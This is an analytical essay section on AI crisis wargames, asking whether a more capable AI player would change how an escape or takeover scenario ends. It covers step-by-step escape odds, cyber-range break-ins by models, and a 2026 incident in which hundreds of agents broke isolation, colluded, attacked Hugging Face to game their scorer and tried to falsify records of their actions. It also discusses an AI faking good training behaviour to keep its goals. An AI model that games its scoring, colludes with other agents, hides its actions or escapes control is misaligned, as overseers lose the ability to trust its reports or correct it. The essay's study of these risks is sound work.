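A model with these strengths can raise the lower bound that a game puts on a superhuman AI's abilities. If the person playing the AI could break into a network half the time and a model could do it 90% of the time, a superhuman AI should succeed at least 90% of the time. A sensible designer would let the model do the hacking and leave the person whatever people still do better.

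How much the bound rises depends on the rest of the plan. Suppose the AI has to break into a network, persuade a technician to ignore an alarm and then stay hidden for a week. If the last two steps succeed 30% and 50% of the time, the whole plan works

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075

of the time with the person's hacking, and

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135

of the time with the model's. The bound nearly doubles, but even perfect hacking could only raise it to 0.15. To get further, the AI player would have to become better at persuasion or at hiding.

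The result is still only a lower bound, because the AI in the scenario is more capable than the model that plays it. But a company that wants to rehearse the escape of its current model can have that model play itself, and Vinge's principle does not apply because there is no gap in ability. The company would still have to give the model the tools and time it would have in a real escape, and the model might behave differently if it recognised the exercise as a game.

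## Whether a more capable player would change how a crisis ends

In a game about a superhuman AI, the player in the AI's role is always less capable than the AI itself, unlike when a company rehearses with its own current model. People who agree on the size of this gap can still disagree about whether it affects the ending. If strategy decides crises, a weak player in that role will often bring about the wrong ending, but if crises depend on luck, resources and missing information, a far better player might have ended up in much the same place.

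### Why extra ability might stop paying

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI may come to outperform people by a wide margin in many fields, but they doubt that it would gain much from plans too complex for people to follow.

Barak and Edelman think that beyond some point in the future, a brilliant planner does no better than a competent one. A strategist has to predict what an action will lead to, and the uncertainty grows the further ahead they look, especially when the result depends on many people. In weather forecasting, similarly, a supercomputer easily beats a rule of thumb for tomorrow, but for a day six months away it can do little better than the seasonal average. A rogue AI might predict very well whether a technician will take a bribe tonight, but not who will be in charge of the laboratory's security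 in two years.

Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if quick thinking were the key to leading a large organisation, its leaders should come from the top 0.1%.

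This evidence is fairly weak, partly because it covers only human levels of ability. Boards may also choose executives for their ambition or connections, and in the same data the executives of larger companies scored higher on the tests than those of smaller ones, so ability seems to matter somewhat.

Their point about training is harder to answer. An AI that learns from its successes has few to learn from when a strategy takes many steps. If each step has a 5% chance of ruining the strategy, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts succeed.

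Barak and Edelman also think a rogue AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, rather than with people alone, as it usually is. Officials would have these tools for well-defined jobs such as finding flaws in software. A crisis game that gives the AI player superhuman hacking ability but gives the officials no AI tools would then overstate the AI's advantage. This depends on the officials being able to trust their tools, which they may not if the rogue AI is the one they had been using.

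### What luck does to a 400-point lead

By the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 0.91. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides half of all games and skill decides the rest. The stronger player's expected score is then

0.5 × 0.909 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70

Someone who saw only the results would estimate the lead at about 150 points. Even a perfect player couldn't score more than 0.75.

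Suppose that the person playing the AI is exactly as able as the officials, while the real AI would be 400 points better. Without the coin, the AI wins 50% of games and 91% of real crises. With the coin, it wins 50% and 70%. The coin roughly halves the error from using a weaker player, from 41 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

Resources can reduce the importance of skill in the same way, but they can also favour one side. Suppose that half of all crises depend only on whether the AI starts with enough computers, and that it has enough in nine out of ten of those. The AI then wins 70% of all crises with the weaker player and 90% with the stronger one. The difference is still 20 points, but a designer who wrongly assumed that the computers favour neither side would underestimate the AI's chances by another 20 points.

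The share of crises that luck decides may also depend on who is playing. Luck might decide half the games between two people but far fewer against a superhuman AI, because a strong player can avoid gambles and prepare a second plan in case the first fails. An AI that expects to become more powerful can also wait for a better moment.

### Many short contests

Some readers thought that Barak and Edelman had asked too much of the AI. One objected that the AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. But the AI also has to recognise that strategy among many that merely look good, and it may be unable to test them. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* argued that the essay concentrates on long-range planning and neglects other routes to loss of control. For instance,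 an AI with its own goals might perform well throughout training so that its developers would leave those goals unchanged. It would have to do well at each task, but it wouldn't have to foresee the next ten years.

Another reply is that a long struggle may consist of many short contests. If an AI has a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, its chance of winning most of them is about 98%. Each contest could be a break-in or a phone call that lasts an hour, and its result would help the AI choose what to try next.

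Small advantages add up like this only if the AI can afford to lose some of the contests. If its developers will shut it down the first time they catch it, a 99% chance of getting away with each step leaves only a 37% chance of getting away with all 100. An AI that exists only on one company's computers is probably in this position. Once it has copies in many places, it can lose a few and carry on, and its extra ability should count for more.

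Hacking and persuasion both give quick feedback. Barak and Edelman list hacking among the fields where they expect AI to surpass people, though they regard it as work for engineers, not leaders. They are sceptical about persuasion, and point out that a parent's greater intelligence helps little in getting a toy away from a child. That is a fair point when the AI, like the parent, has to persuade one stubborn person. But if it needs a technician's help and any technician will do, it can approach thousands and continue with those who seem willing.

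### The network that held against the earlier model

Hacking provides the clearest evidence that a better player can change the result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute had planted a way in for models to find in earlier networks, but it planted none in Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure.

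The models began on a computer that was connected to the network but had no login details for it. They had to gain administrative control of the section that held the fictional company's research, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
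|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection ran on the network's computers, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the ones that faced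 the outside world. On the other hand, the institute thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

A real company with a security team on duty might therefore have stopped the Astra models. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced no defenders either, and it never got in. The newer models also couldn't have benefited from an overly generous adjudicator, because the network itself determined whether an attack worked.

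If a company with this network had rehearsed an attack with GPT-5.6 Sol as the AI player, it would have concluded that the network could withstand the attack, which was true against GPT-5.6 Sol but not against its successors. People who say that crisis games understate the threat have this error in mind, and here the institute could detect it by running the stronger player.

Greater capability usually raises the chance of success rather than turning certain failure into certain success. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category.

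One reason a jump can be so large is that breaking into a whole network takes many steps. An earlier and easier network from AISI required 32, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete them all, did so in three of ten attempts. If every step has to work and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, its chance of completing all 32 is

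0.9^32 ≈ 0.03

and if it succeeds 99% of the time, the chance is

0.99^32 ≈ 0.72

Real attackers can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show that if each step depends on ability, a longer task can turn a small advantage into a large one. A long contest therefore doesn't necessarily make skill less valuable, and Barak and Edelman's argument also depends on events that the attacker can neither foresee nor correct for. A security team that noticed the intrusion and changed its defences would have caused some of these events.

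### Forecasting and negotiating

World politics gives much slower feedback. Forecasting tournaments come close to testing whether ability still helps there, because they compare forecasters of different skill on the same events. They often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

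*Foresight Arena* (2026) cites 2024 results on a question set called ForecastBench. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096, and the general public scored about 0.121. The best language models of the time scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on some questions, and 0.136 when they couldn't.

Those models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, are far behind today's, so their scores don't show whether AI or expert forecasters are ahead in December 2026. The gap between the public and the superforecasters may change less over time. The public's score was 0.129 better than the score for always answering 50%, and the superforecasters' score was only 0.025 better than the public's. Barak and Edelman would expect roughly this pattern if extra skill soon stopped helping.

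It would also leave room for forecasts much better than the superforecasters'. As *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out, social events can be predicted only up to some limit, and nobody knows where the limit is. Language models can read far more than a person and revise their forecasts faster, so they may get closer to it than people have.

In a more recent test, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the football tournament before kick-off. They report that such models can differ in how well they judge their own confidence and place bets even when they predict the same results. Agreement between models could mean that each has found whatever is predictable about a match, or that they all miss the same things. The four models were also too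 similar in ability to show what a much better forecaster would add.

Forecasting is only part of strategy, because a player can act to make a prediction come true. An AI that wants a minister to resign can leak one document, see how the newspapers react and then decide whether to leak another, without having to predict which scandal will bring the minister down.

The board game Diplomacy tests both negotiation and planning. Seven players bargain in private and then all move at once, with no dice. In 2022 researchers at Meta reported in the journal *Science* that their program Cicero had played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Greater ability evidently helped when players were trying to outguess each other. But Diplomacy has a fixed list of moves and a clear winner, so Cicero's makers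 could train it on a huge number of games.

The open-ended wargames with language models don't provide a comparable result. Lamparth and colleagues compared the actions models and experts chose, but not the results of those actions. In Wolfe's exercise, experts judged whether the chatbot's moves made sense for Russia, but nobody measured whether an experienced person would have achieved more for Russia from the same position. It is still mostly a matter of opinion whether a superhuman strategist would do much better than a good human one over months of politics.

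### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents left a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account, but they report that any removal that mattered to their conclusions was disclosed.

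OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing mark anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal answers. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something that would help the others.

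Earlier exercises had included parts of this. RAND's 2025 script had large numbers of autonomous agents breaking into computer systems. It also had deaths, captured factories and agents that spread around the world, none of which Wijk and colleagues describe. The script left out the agents' motives, and Smith and colleagues report that the officials asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and psychology. The introductory scenario of The Treacherous Turn came closer, since its AI also tries to raise its score. But that scenario has only one AI, and neither exercise involved hundreds of agents with separate tasks recruiting each other to cheat.

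The incident is also relevant to the dispute over whether a crisis game should treat AIs as united. A reader of Kwa's account had expected AIs with different instructions to pursue different goals. The agents at OpenAI had different tasks but still cooperated, though they sometimes came into conflict and were all trying to fool the same scorer.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had read OpenAI's first account of the incident and still got its main features wrong. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a few agents that happened to get out separately and wanted the answers. She hadn't expected them to help each other or to try to falsify the records of their own actions. Vinge's principle doesn't seem to explain her surprise, because a person could easily have imagined agents working together to cheat in an exam. To include such agents in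 a game, a designer would have needed a better idea of how current models behave, not a cleverer AI player.

The number of agents may have mattered more than the ability of each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got into the UK's simulated network, was one of the models involved. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even given a very long time. An exercise with a single copy of GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have understated the danger from hundreds of copies. The comparison isn't exact, because a second, unusually persistent OpenAI model was also involved and the targets were different.

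It is hard to say whether more capable agents would have changed the ending. By the morning of 12 July the attack was losing momentum, partly because it had revealed little about the scoring and partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. More capable agents might also have run out of time, or they might have found a way to get more before their runs ended. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of the scorer. If so, a different goal might have changed the ending even if the agents were no more capable.

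One incident can't settle whether a more capable player would change how a crisis ends, especially since people know only about the incidents that somebody noticed. If a more capable group has ever hidden its actions successfully, those actions are missing from the record.
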